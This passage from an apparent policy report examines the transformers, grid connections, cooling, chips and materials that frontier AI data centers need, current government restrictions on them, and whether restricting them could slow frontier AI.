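Funding is small so far. According to RMI, the Department of Energy received $375 million in January 2026 for the grid equipment supply chain. That is less than Hitachi Energy is spending on one new factory in Virginia. More money under the Act depends partly on Congress. RMI expects the quickest gains from expanding existing plants.

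In an emergency, the energy secretary can also use section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to order temporary grid connections and keep power plants running. Congress could exempt the sites from other permits. These steps could remove months or years of studies and hearings, but adding a data center to a power line that is already full would still overload it.

### Getting more from the transformers that exist

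A common proposal is for the federal government to stockpile standard transformers. *The Unnoticed Component That Could Cripple America's Grid* (Burns, 2025) favors a modest reserve but notes that large units are hard to stockpile because they are expensive and varied. RMI suggests a "virtual" reserve, in which the government acts as an anchor buyer or a buyer of last resort. Either could help in a later emergency, but a reserve that starts buying now would make other buyers wait longer.

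Standard transformer designs would help sooner. At a power factor of 0.95, supplying 20 GW takes about 105 transformers of 200 MVA. If the government ordered identical ones, factories could skip most of the design work after the first. Repair shops can also rewind old transformers, which avoids the shortage of core steel by reusing the core.

Operators can run transformers above their rating too, at the cost of a shorter life. A common engineering rule for ordinary paper insulation is

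aging rate = 2^(ΔT ÷ 6)

where ΔT is how many degrees Celsius the hottest part of the winding is above its design temperature. Running 10 percent above the rating typically adds about 12 degrees, so the insulation ages four times as fast, and 18 months of use costs six years of life. Cold weather can offset the extra heat. A data center gains less from this than a utility does, because its load barely falls at night and the transformer gets little time to cool. If every substation accepted the extra 10 percent, the program would need about ten fewer transformers.

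### How fast each input could arrive

The ranges below are the author's own estimates, in months from the decision. The middle column shows the shortest plausible time until an input no longer delays the full 20 GW, achieved mostly by diverting supply from other users. The last column shows how long substantial new production capacity would take to have an effect.

| Input | Shortest plausible time for 20 GW | New capacity |
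|---|---|---|
| Legacy chips | 3 to 6 | 12 to 36 |
| Specialty materials | 4 to 10 | 18 to 36 |
| Cooling equipment | 8 to 14 | 12 to 24 |
| Transformers and switchgear | 9 to 18 | 18 to 36 |
| Grid connection or on-site power | 18 to 30 | 36 to 60 |

Legacy chips come first because other industries buy many of them. The low figure is based on server makers using existing stocks and chips meant for other customers. The high figure includes about five months to turn blank wafers into finished servers and one more month for testing. Adding capacity takes a year or more even in an empty cleanroom, and about three years in a new plant.

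Glass cloth and other materials for chip packages take at least four months to pass through several factories and reach a server. US priority orders do not bind a Japanese company like Nittobo, so the high figure adds six months for negotiations with suppliers and their governments.

Cooling equipment normally takes 6 to 9 months to arrive, and installation might add another 2 to 5. If every site used chillers like those at Colossus 2, the program would need 8,500 to 9,900 of them. Makers would have to divert many from offices and hospitals, although warm-water designs with dry coolers would reduce the number of chillers needed.

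Transformers could be in service in nine months if the government redirected units that factories were finishing for utilities. Finding those units would take three months, and shipping them, adapting the substations and testing everything would take another six. Building new units at the front of the queue would take 16 to 18 months, with 12 to 14 for manufacturing and four for shipping and installation. Most large transformers are made abroad, where priority orders don't apply, but the government could use the Act's power to allocate materials to make US utilities give up transformers after they arrive. It would have to do the same for high-voltage breakers, which take two to three years in the normal queue.

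Power is the slowest input. A large gas plant takes about a year to finish after its turbines arrive, so only turbines shipped in the first six months could run by month 18. GE Vernova aims to make 20 GW of gas turbines a year, so taking half its output for those six months would provide 5 GW. A less successful effort would provide perhaps 2 GW. Portable turbines and engines might add 3 to 5 GW, given that xAI assembled nearly 1.8 GW in about a year. Interruptible grid service at 33 to 67 sites the size of xAI's first would add 5 to 10 GW.

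Together these sources supply 10 to 20 GW by month 18, so the program meets its deadline only if all of them do well. If they supply only 10 GW, the remaining 10 GW takes another year at 10 GW of turbines a year, which gives the upper limit of 30 months. These figures leave out spare generators, so off-grid sites would sometimes run at reduced power.

Skilled labor might become the next bottleneck. Krug reports that by 1944, manpower was the only really tight resource left in American war production. He describes shortages in particular skills and places, which kept shifting as military needs changed. Dozens of data centers built at once would compete for the same high-voltage electricians, and training more takes years.

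### Who pays

The sites would cost $540 billion to $630 billion at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. AI companies would probably pay most of that, since they would own the computers. Reallocation would burden others. A utility that gave up a transformer would go back to the end of the queue and have less protection if an old one failed while it waited. Carmakers would lose chips, and people near the portable turbines would breathe the exhaust.

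The electricity would come partly from other users. The 20 GW is only 1.5 percent of the country's rated generating capacity, but some regions have almost no spare capacity on the hottest and coldest days. If the government let the new sites keep running at those times, it would have to cut off power to factories or homes instead.

A federal purchase commitment would shift most of the risk of building too much from transformer makers to taxpayers. The makers have been cautious about expanding because earlier booms ended in busts. The government has misjudged demand before. Late in the Second World War, it approved a $132 million expansion of truck tire production, and by July 1945, while Japan was still fighting, Wilson's office had cut it to $22 million.

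## How governments restrict these inputs today

Many governments already restrict these inputs, though few of the measures are aimed at AI. US cities refuse permits, grid operators turn down new connections, and China decides which foreign buyers can have its gallium.

### Chokepoints and bottlenecks

An input is a bottleneck if it is scarce and a chokepoint if an identifiable party can deny it to others. Large power transformers are a bottleneck for many US sites but not a chokepoint, because over 260 companies make power transformers and no single company or country could cut off every buyer. Gallium is a chokepoint but not a bottleneck. China makes 99 percent of it and can refuse to export it, but a refusal would delay few data centers because converter makers can use silicon transistors instead. T-glass is both, because it is scarce and comes mostly from one Japanese company.

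A grid connection is a chokepoint for one site, because the local utility or government can block it. For the whole country, the effect also depends on whether the developer can build elsewhere:

share of national capacity lost = area's share × share of its projects that cannot move

If a state with 20 percent of a country's planned capacity bans new sites and half of that capacity can move to other states in time, the country loses 10 percent of the total.

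The table lists the main restrictions.

| Measure | Who decides | What they deny or make costlier, and to whom | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's Executive Order 62 | Governor | State environmental permits, to data centers of 50 MW or more | Protecting electricity bills, the grid, water and air |
| City and county moratoria in the US | Local officials or voters | Zoning and building approval, to new data centers | Limiting power use, water use and noise |
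| Limits in Dublin, Amsterdam and Singapore | Grid operators, city and national governments | Connections or land, to new data centers | Keeping enough power and land for other users |
| US Executive Order 14420 | Energy secretary | Some foreign grid equipment, to US buyers | Preventing sabotage and supply cutoffs |
| US tariffs | President and trade officials | Foreign steel, transformers and chips, to US importers | Protecting US industry and security |
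| China's export licenses | Commerce ministry | Gallium, germanium and rare earths, to foreign buyers | National security |

### State moratoria

New York became the first state to pause large data centers on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. The pause lasts until state officials finish a study of the industry's effects, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline. The order exempts projects whose applications were already complete and does not affect those that need only local permits. It can have only a small effect on the national buildout, because data centers seeking a grid connection in New York totaled nearly 12 GW in May, compared with 474 GW of large loads in Texas's queue in August.

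Earthjustice (2026) welcomed the pause, arguing that one in four New Yorkers already cannot afford their energy bills and that AI data centers raise those bills and add pollution. Business groups said the pause could hurt the state's economy (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*). *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that AI advocates were more worried that Democrats in other states would copy the pause.

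New York's legislature wants to go further than the state's moratorium. Its bill would apply to data centers of 20 MW or more, create separate electricity and water rates for large data centers, and require public hearings. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that the bill was on its way to Governor Hochul on December 2.

Maine was nearly the first state to pause new data center projects. Its legislators approved a pause until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it. By July, legislators in 14 states had introduced bills to restrict new data centers, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026).

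In Oregon, Governor Tina Kotek told state agencies to stop work on data center requests for state land through July 1, 2027 (Oregon Governor's Office, *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*). She later asked the state environmental regulator to pause permits too, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls a de facto moratorium. Before she requested the permit pause, local officials in eastern Oregon expected her push to have little effect on expansion there, and Amazon was proceeding with another data center near Boardman (OPB, *Kotek's push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon*, 2026).

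The Trump administration treats AI as a top national priority. Its executive orders speed up federal permits but do not override state authority over land use, zoning or utilities, as Scarboro and Miller (2026) explain in *Federal AI Data Center Policy Meets Resistance from State Lawmakers*.

### Local pauses in court

By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause new data centers (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Developers have sued several of these local governments, and the outcomes of two early cases favored the developers.

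In May, Hill County, Texas, adopted a development pause of up to one year. The developer RCM Hill had spent 16 months and nearly $1 million securing the right to buy land for a 1,235 MW site, according to its *Plaintiff’s Original Complaint* (2026). RCM Hill sued for $100 million, and in early June the county replaced the pause with a checklist for developers. Texas cities can zone land, but counties usually have no power to block development. The law firm K&L Gates, in *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026), takes the quick repeal as a sign that the developer was right that the county lacked this power. The county's top official, Shane Brassell, still called the pause a success because some of the less desirable projects left, according to Goldenstein (2026).

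Imperial County, California, stopped approving data centers in June after an outcry over a complex that could use more power than the whole county did in 2024 (KPBS, *After months of public pressure, Imperial County passes temporary moratorium*, 2026). In July, it extended the pause by ten and a half months. A state court then ordered the county to set the pause aside because the county's findings did not meet all the requirements of state law. The ruling may help the developer only temporarily, since by August 31 the county was drafting a new moratorium to address the court's objections (Imperial County, 2026).

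In another suit, a landowner in Eagan, Minnesota, argues that the city has no authority to suspend development (MPR News, *Lawsuit filed against city of Eagan over one-year data center moratorium*, 2026). In North Carolina, a company planning a 750 MW project claims that it had vested rights and had invested $11 million before Chatham County's moratorium began (North State Journal, *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium*, 2026). A builder is suing Monroe Township, New Jersey, for $300 million after the township denied its application (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *A South Jersey town banned data centers*, 2026). A claim that large could make a small town back down even if the town has a good case.

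### What the November elections changed

On November 3, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot contests (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition, including five complete bans and 12 partial ones, and rejected 13 measures that favored data centers. Ohio had 21 of the contests. Four places there banned data centers using more than 25 MW (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*), a limit that rules out any frontier site. In an October poll, 71 percent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new construction.

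The measures probably have little direct effect on AI. At least nine of the 41 were non-binding, and most of the others each apply to a single town, so a developer who has not yet bought land can often look in the next county. Developers can't move a site already under construction, but few of the measures target such sites.

State elections could matter much more, especially in Texas. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had urged Governor Greg Abbott to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Democrats also won the Texas House, but not the Senate, so any new law will need Republican votes. Some Republicans may support one, since Abbott, a Republican, ordered the audit that held up grid connections in August. Texas still exempts data centers from sales tax, at a projected cost of nearly $3.3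 billion.

The analytics firm Orennia estimates that the elections put 191 GW of planned US capacity at new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden (2026), in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). That is more than nine times the facility power of all 99 AI sites on Epoch AI's November list. Developers would never have built much of it anyway, so the figure is a better measure of how widespread the political risk is than of how much capacity the country will lose.

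### Dublin, Amsterdam and Singapore

Cities abroad have restricted data centers for longer, and their experience shows what happens after a pause.

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they used so much of its scarce land and electricity. It began accepting applications again in 2022, but in 2023 it chose only four operators, which received about 80 MW in total. In 2024 it promised at least another 300 MW. By then many developers had gone to Johor, the Malaysian state next door, where capacity, including planned sites, rose from about 10 MW in 2021 to more than 1,000 MW in 2024. The timing suggests that Singapore's pause moved a lot of construction across the border, though cheap land and power would have attracted some developers anyway.

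Ireland's grid operator stopped taking new data center applications around Dublin in about 2022. Data centers' share of the country's metered electricity still rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024, because companies that already had connection agreements kept building and filling their sites. A pause on new connections therefore takes years to reduce growth. Ireland reopened applications only in December 2025, so the first sites under its new rules are probably years from opening.

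Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer paused new data centers in 2019 and allowed them again a year later, with limits on where developers could build and how much power they could use. The pause gave officials time to write the rules, but a year was too short to build substations. Despite the limits, the grid ran out of capacity, and in 2025 Amsterdam ruled out new data centers until at least 2030.

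Supporters of these limits can point to homes and factories that would otherwise wait for power. The main argument against the limits is that a country loses investment and the computing moves somewhere with a dirtier grid or weaker rules.

### Executive Order 14420

On August 26, 2026, President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign equipment in the US grid. His order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, lets the energy secretary ban a purchase if the equipment comes from abroad, the supplier has ties to a "covered foreign entity", and the deal poses an undue risk of sabotage, supply disruption or other harm to national security. The White House numbered the order 14420, but the Federal Register (2026) printed it as 14421.

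The executive order's covered entities include countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm McGuireWoods expects China to be among them, according to its article *Executive Order Expands Scrutiny of Foreign-Produced Bulk-Power Equipment*. The listed equipment includes substation transformers, high-voltage breakers, protective relays, turbines, backup generators and some uninterruptible power supplies. Local distribution equipment and much of what is inside a data center are outside the order, but the substation transformer that connects a frontier site to the transmission grid is probably covered.

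The Department of Energy has until December 24 to publish rules identifying the suppliers and equipment. The prohibition already applies to transactions initiated after August 26, even under older contracts, and the order does not define "initiated". A developer who orders a Chinese transformer before the rules appear may therefore be unable to install it. The secretary can also require owners to disconnect or replace equipment already in use, after considering reliability and whether replacements are available.

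In *What the US executive order on bulk-power systems gets right* (2026), Landon Derentz of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, calls the order a critical step because a hostile government could use weaknesses in the grid to pressure the US into changing its policies. His colleague Frank Willey is most concerned about battery systems, whose controllers have smart components that an attacker could reach remotely. The steel and copper in a transformer have no software, so the security argument is weaker for them, though the transformer's controls may have some.

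Their coauthor Morgan Bazilian warns that utilities already wait years for equipment. Trump's order discouraged purchases from some of the foreign factories with spare capacity, four months after he found that US industry could not supply enough of this equipment. If a Chinese maker can deliver in a year and the usual suppliers take 128 weeks, losing access to that maker could delay a site by almost a year and a half. The delay should be shorter for developers willing to buy from Turkey, South Korea or India.

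Trump issued a similar order in 2020, and that December his energy secretary barred utilities serving critical defense facilities from buying certain Chinese equipment. President Biden soon suspended and then revoked the ban, according to APPA. The new order's effect depends on how many suppliers the rules exclude and how long they last.

### Tariffs

Tariffs raise the price of foreign supplies but don't block them. In June 2025 Trump doubled the tariff on most imported steel to 50 percent, and in August the Commerce Department extended it to the steel inside imported transformers. In April 2026 the administration began taxing the full value of many products containing steel, rather than just the steel in them. It set a reduced rate of 15 percent through 2027 for some grid equipment.

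Taxing steel alone would hurt US transformer factories. Suppose core steel makes up 20 percent of a transformer's price. A US factory that imports the steel pays a tariff equal to

0.5 × 20% = 10% of the transformer's price

while a foreign factory avoids it by using the same steel at home. A 15 percent tariff on the finished transformer turns that 10-point disadvantage into a 5-point advantage. Cleveland-Cliffs, the only US maker of grain-oriented steel, supported the extension to finished products for this reason. The case for protection is that without it the country could lose its last mill. But US buyers still import most of their large transformers, so for now the tariff mostly makes a scarce product more expensive.

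A 15 percent tariff on transformers will barely affect AI companies. At recent European prices, it adds $6 million to $8 million to the cost of a one-gigawatt site's substation transformers, less than the cost of one day's delay in the Carnegie Endowment's model. Utilities buy far more transformers than AI companies do and pass the cost of the tariff on to their customers, many of whom already blame data centers for higher bills.

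The United States has charged a 50 percent tariff on legacy chips imported directly from China since January 2025, and the rate is due to rise in June 2027. Supporters want to protect chipmakers outside China from subsidized Chinese competition. However, the tariff does not cover chips that arrive inside servers, pumps and relays.

### China's export licenses

China has required licenses for gallium and germanium exports since August 2023. Each exporter has to tell the commerce ministry who will use the metal and for what. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, China banned shipments of both metals to American buyers. It suspended the ban in November 2025, initially for a year, but kept the license requirement.

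The ban hurt germanium buyers much more than gallium buyers. Gallium imports rose in 2025 even though the ban covered most of the year. Buyers could evidently get gallium through other countries or from stocks held there, while germanium had fewer alternative sources. Neither shortage appears to have delayed a frontier data center.

Restrictions on rare earths had a faster effect. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced broad new tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven of them. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May because it lacked rare-earth magnets. Yttrium, one of the seven, is used in the ceramic coatings that protect gas turbine blades from heat. By late 2025, its price outside China had risen more than tenfold. That is a concern for data centers that plan to generate their own power, although turbine makers already had backlogs that were years long.

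China says that the metals have military uses and that other countries also control such exports. The United States calls the controls economic coercion, and their timing supports that view, since China tightened them within days of American trade measures. Of the restrictions in the table, these are the most closely tied to AI policy, because China imposed the 2024 ban in response to US limits on its access to AI hardware. A long cutoff would reduce China's influence, because the planned gallium plants in Louisiana and Australia depend on buyers who no longer trust Chinese supply, and each new restriction makes such buyers easier to find.

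## Could these inputs be used to slow frontier AI?

A governance lever is a chokepoint that one or more governments can deliberately use to shape what companies build. Officials who restrict data centers today mostly want to hold down utility bills or protect water supplies or national security, but some US politicians want to slow AI itself. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would stop construction of new AI data centers until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. Sanders's Senate office called it a "reasonable pause" for the safety of humanity. The bill targets whole buildings, but a government could instead try restricting transformers, grid connections or any other input a data center needs.

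### The argument in six premises

For a low-tech input to work as a lever, six premises have to be true of it:

1. Frontier AI needs the input in bulk, in amounts too large to hoard or smuggle.
2. Nothing can replace it soon.
3. A few parties can deny it.
4. Those parties can tell its use for AI from its other uses.
5. Denying it to AI companies costs everyone else little.
6. The effect lasts long enough to matter.

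The argument fails if any of its six premises is false. For example, a government gains little from controlling a material that builders can replace in three months, even if few companies supply it. If each premise independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all six are true would be about 26 percent (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

### The criteria for AI chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked a similar question about AI chips. They argue that computing power is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because it has four properties:

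- **Detectable.** Large-scale AI takes thousands of specialized chips in data centers that draw a lot of power.
- **Excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, but anyone with access to a data set or an algorithm can copy it.
- **Quantifiable.** Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed.
- **Concentrated supply.** One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

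They rate each ingredient on these properties:

| Property | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

A large power transformer also has most of these properties. It can weigh 400 tons, a supplier can refuse to sell it, and its capacity is on its nameplate. But its supply is not concentrated, and it is not specific to AI, a weakness the four criteria do not cover. Sastry and colleagues define AI chips as high-end data center chips meant for AI, so tracking them means tracking AI, whereas transformers also go to steel mills, hospitals and housing developments.

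### Objections and replies

The need for bulk is the easiest premise to defend. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a given task takes, but so far companies have used the savings to build more capable models, and the largest sites have kept growing. The premise is weaker for inputs that are essential but small, such as management controllers, because a company could store enough for several sites in a warehouse.

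Substitution is a more serious problem. A builder without a grid connection can burn gas on site, as xAI did, and a builder without chillers can often use dry coolers. Limits on transformers are harder to get around, since on-site turbines also require transformers and switchgear, and T-glass has no good substitute yet. Cooling equipment and gallium have substitutes that don't depend on the restricted input.

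Few low-tech inputs have a supplier that could cut off every buyer. Even without controlling suppliers, a government can slow frontier AI development on its own territory by refusing permission to build data centers or connect them to the grid. Builders can still go to other countries.

Telling AI from other uses is hard because an electrical transformer works the same way whether it supplies a training cluster or a bank's servers. According to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill would cover any facility that develops or runs AI models at scale. It would also cover any facility with a peak load above 20 MW that uses either high-performance racks or liquid cooling. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge objects in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that many ordinary cloud data centers fit this description, and that AI made up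 only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025.

A narrower definition, such as a limit of 100 MW per site and 50 kW per rack (about five times what an ordinary rack uses), would spare most ordinary data centers. Companies could get around the rack limit by spacing out their chips, but they would need more floor space and longer cables. Utilities can also ask customers what they are computing. Hydro-Québec, for example, has a separate rate for large cryptocurrency miners. It is much harder to tell whether a site is being used to train a new model or to answer users' questions, because the same chips can do both.

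The cost to others depends on where the government intervenes. If it reduced the total supply of transformers, utilities would suffer before AI companies, which can outbid them. If it denied transformers only to AI sites, other buyers would get theirs sooner, and most of the cost would fall on the AI industry and its customers. Scaled up, the Carnegie Endowment's estimate implies that delaying 10 GW by a year would cost owners about $55 billion. That excludes both losses to people who would have used the AI and any harm the delay prevents.

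Past losses of supply often ended within about a year, which suggests that cutting off an input would not slow frontier AI for long. Finding another supplier does not end a legal restriction, however. It lasts until politicians or judges remove it, though they can do so quickly, as they did in Hill County, Texas.

A restriction may also take effect too late. Because buyers wait so long for large transformers, banning new orders would hardly affect sites that open before mid-2029. Banning new construction would work sooner, since sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Refusing to connect sites that are almost finished to the grid would work immediately, but their owners have the most to lose and so the strongest reasons to sue.

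### How the inputs score

The scores below are rough judgments about how well each input would serve a government that wants to slow frontier AI within about two years. A score of 2 means the premise mostly holds, 1 means it partly holds, and 0 means it fails.

| Input | Needed in bulk | No quick substitute | Few can deny it | AI use visible | Low cost to others | Lasting effect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
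| Transformers and switchgear | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Many makers and many other customers |
| Grid connection | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | One utility can refuse, but builders can generate their own power |
| Cooling equipment | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Several designs and many makers |
| Legacy chips | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Cars and medical devices use them too |
| Specialty materials (T-glass) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | One dominant maker, but other electronics also use it |
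| AI chips | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Few makers and few other uses, but China is developing its own |

Only grid connections, T-glass and AI chips have no scores of 0. T-glass represents the specialty materials because it is the strongest candidate among them. Gallium, for example, would score 0 for substitutes. But restricting T-glass would slow AI only by reducing the supply of chips. Japan would control the restrictions, and phone makers would lose supplies too.

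Restricting grid connections is therefore the best way to slow frontier AI at the data center site itself. Transformers would score higher if a government controlled who may install them, but that would amount to deciding who may build data centers.

### What a twelve-month delay would do

Suppose a government does manage to delay every new frontier site. If the largest site normally doubles in size every T months, a delay of d months leaves it at this fraction of the size it would have had:

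2^(−d/T)

At the recent doubling time of ten months, a twelve-month delay would leave the largest site at about 44 percent (2^(−12/10)) of the size it would otherwise have been on the same date.

That trend may not last. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks implies a doubling time of about 20 months, so the table shows both rates.

| Delay | Size if sites double every 10 months | Size if sites double every 20 months |
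|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 81% | 90% |
| 6 months | 66% | 81% |
| 12 months | 44% | 66% |
| 24 months | 19% | 44% |

Making a site smaller does not necessarily slow AI progress by the same proportion. The sites on Epoch AI's November list, which total about 20 GW, would keep running. According to Epoch AI, such sites typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Raising the average from 70 to 80 percent across the listed sites would use another 2 GW without new construction. AI companies could also move chips from serving customers to training new models, at the cost of some revenue.

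Chips would also keep improving. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year. An owner who replaced every chip at an existing site a year later could get about 1.4 times the computing power from the same substation, although an older data hall might need new cooling.

Better algorithms would add to this. Suppose they let a company do three times as much with the same computing power each year, which is close to some past estimates for language models. The largest site's effective computing power would then change over the year as follows:

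no delay: 2.3 (site size) × 1.4 (chips) × 3 (algorithms) ≈ 9.7 times

twelve-month delay: 1 × 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 times

Without the delay, the site would have reached 4.2 times its starting level in seven to eight months. A year's construction delay would therefore set effective computing power back by only four to five months. The setback would be longer if owners could not afford to replace their chips, or if researchers made slower progress on algorithms because they had less computing power for experiments.

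### Building abroad

Companies could avoid a US restriction by building in another country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate how long a typical large AI data center takes from project approval to first operation, including sites that generate their own power. Their estimates are about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

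A twelve-month delay would raise the US figure to 36 months, so a company choosing where to build could save over a year by going to the UAE. A company halfway through a US project would have less reason to move. It would have 24 months left, including the delay, while starting again in the UAE would take 22 months and waste much of what it had already spent. In the Carnegie ranking of ten countries by the value of a data center, a one-year delay moves the United States from second to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

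These estimates do not include the war with Iran. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that if the war is long, a site in the UAE would be worth 7.8 percent less than one in the United States. A one-year delay would reduce the value of the US site by only 5.5 percent, so some companies would still prefer to wait for the US site.

Purser expects a US moratorium to push construction abroad, as Singapore's pause did. Foreign sites are already large. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected a site in Johor, Malaysia, to have computing power equivalent to 490,000 Nvidia H100 chips by October, almost five times that of the world's largest site two years earlier. It expected OpenAI's site in the UAE to reach the equivalent of 2 million H100s by January 2028, compared with 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana.

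The US government could respond by refusing to export chips to countries without similar rules. The moratorium bill includes such a ban, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. Purser objects that the ban would make chip exports depend on American labor and environmental priorities unrelated to AI safety. A restriction on buildings would also then need a restriction on chips to work.

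Export bans would not stop China from using its own chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that China has more than enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make, so low-tech inputs are not holding it back. They expect its AI chip production to be only 1 to 2 percent of the US level in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger has 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest site. Alibaba's site in Zhangbei is bigger, with the equivalent of 130,000 H100s, or about 12 percent of what Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have by July.

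If the record for computing power keeps doubling every seven months, a site with 12 percent of the record is about 21 months behind. A one-year pause in the United States could use up more than half of that lead. The pause would probably use up less, because China's shortage of chips makes it hard for China to grow that fast.

### Spreading training over many sites

A company that cannot get permission or power for a huge campus could build several smaller sites and train one model across all of them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) describes a hypothetical 10 GW spread over 23 US sites. Each site would be near a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber would link the sites.

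Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. At each step, the computers process a batch of text and calculate how to change every parameter. In Epoch AI's design, each site processes part of the batch, and the sites combine their results before the next step. A 100-day training run has about 1.8 million steps, so each can take roughly 4.8 seconds.

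The sites have to exchange their results quickly, or the chips will sit idle. Light takes 0.024 seconds to travel 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The model in the example has 72 trillion parameters. If each takes 16 bits, sending them over a link that carries 6 petabits (6 million billion bits) a second takes 0.19 seconds:

0.024 + 0.19 ≈ 0.22 seconds per step

That is less than 5 percent of the time for each step, so spreading out the training would add at most five days to a 100-day run. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

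This would help companies avoid limits on very large campuses, but they would still need about as much transformer capacity in total. A low enough limit on the size of each site could also make this design unworkable. Each site needs two 6-petabit links, and each rack can send 28.8 terabits a second, so a site needs at least 417 racks, which use about 80 MW. The bill's 20 MW threshold is well below that. But a smaller model or less frequent exchanges would allow smaller sites. Much of modern training is also generating practice data, which is easier to spread out.

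Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, disagrees with Epoch AI and rates the portability of training as low because thousands of chips have to stay synchronized. His rating is a qualitative comparison, while Epoch AI calculates the delays for a network planned in advance. Both can be right, since a company could design a new group of linked sites for training but could not quickly move a training run to sites without those links.

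Companies still prefer to train on a single campus, because long links between sites add engineering work and more ways for a training run to fail. Epoch AI expects them to spread training across sites only when they cannot get enough power in one place. A restriction on large campuses could therefore encourage companies to spread out, which would make later restrictions harder to enforce.

Training over the ordinary internet is a more distant concern. Epoch AI finds that the scale of such projects is growing about 20-fold a year, but considers them unlikely to match the computing power used for frontier training this decade. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* concludes that governments should still be able to track who trains frontier models, although a shift to reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, could make this harder.

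### The case for a lever

People who want to use these inputs to slow AI worry that its capabilities are growing faster than anyone can make it safe. The summary of the moratorium bill quotes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who want a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely. Data centers are an attractive target because they are hard to hide and officials already decide whether they get land and power. A government could also require companies to disclose what they plan to run before they connect to the grid, which would be useful even if it never refused a connection.

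Limiting electricity would also work when other controls fail, because smuggled chips and chips bought before export controls began still need power. There is public support too, since 70 percent of Americans oppose AI data centers in their area, according to a Gallup poll that Giella cites in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

The strongest objection is that a delay only helps if someone uses the time well. The moratorium would last until Congress had also dealt with jobs, electricity rates, subsidies and union labor. That could take years and might do little for safety. Sanders has since proposed more direct limits. In September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until federal safety rules are in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

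### The case for removing the bottlenecks

Others want governments to remove these bottlenecks. AI companies have a commercial reason to want this. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy. In 2025, Anthropic asked the US government for faster permits, loans for makers of turbines and grid equipment, and strategic reserves of both. Koopman and Frazier argue in *The problem with pausing data centers* that pausing data centers means pausing AI itself, and that politicians would end up rationing progress.

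The strategic argument is that the countries with the most computing power will have the most influence over how AI develops. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, which would raise the risk of accidents. They also argue that a clear lead would put democracies under less pressure to cut corners on safety. They therefore want faster permits and grid connections in democracies, along with joint work on safety.

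They say they want to increase democracies' share of the buildout, not speed up the whole of it. However, faster construction in democracies would raise the world total unless construction slowed elsewhere, which their proposals do not ensure. A larger lead also reduces the pressure on safety only if companies and governments use it to be more careful rather than to race each other.

### The case for using chips instead

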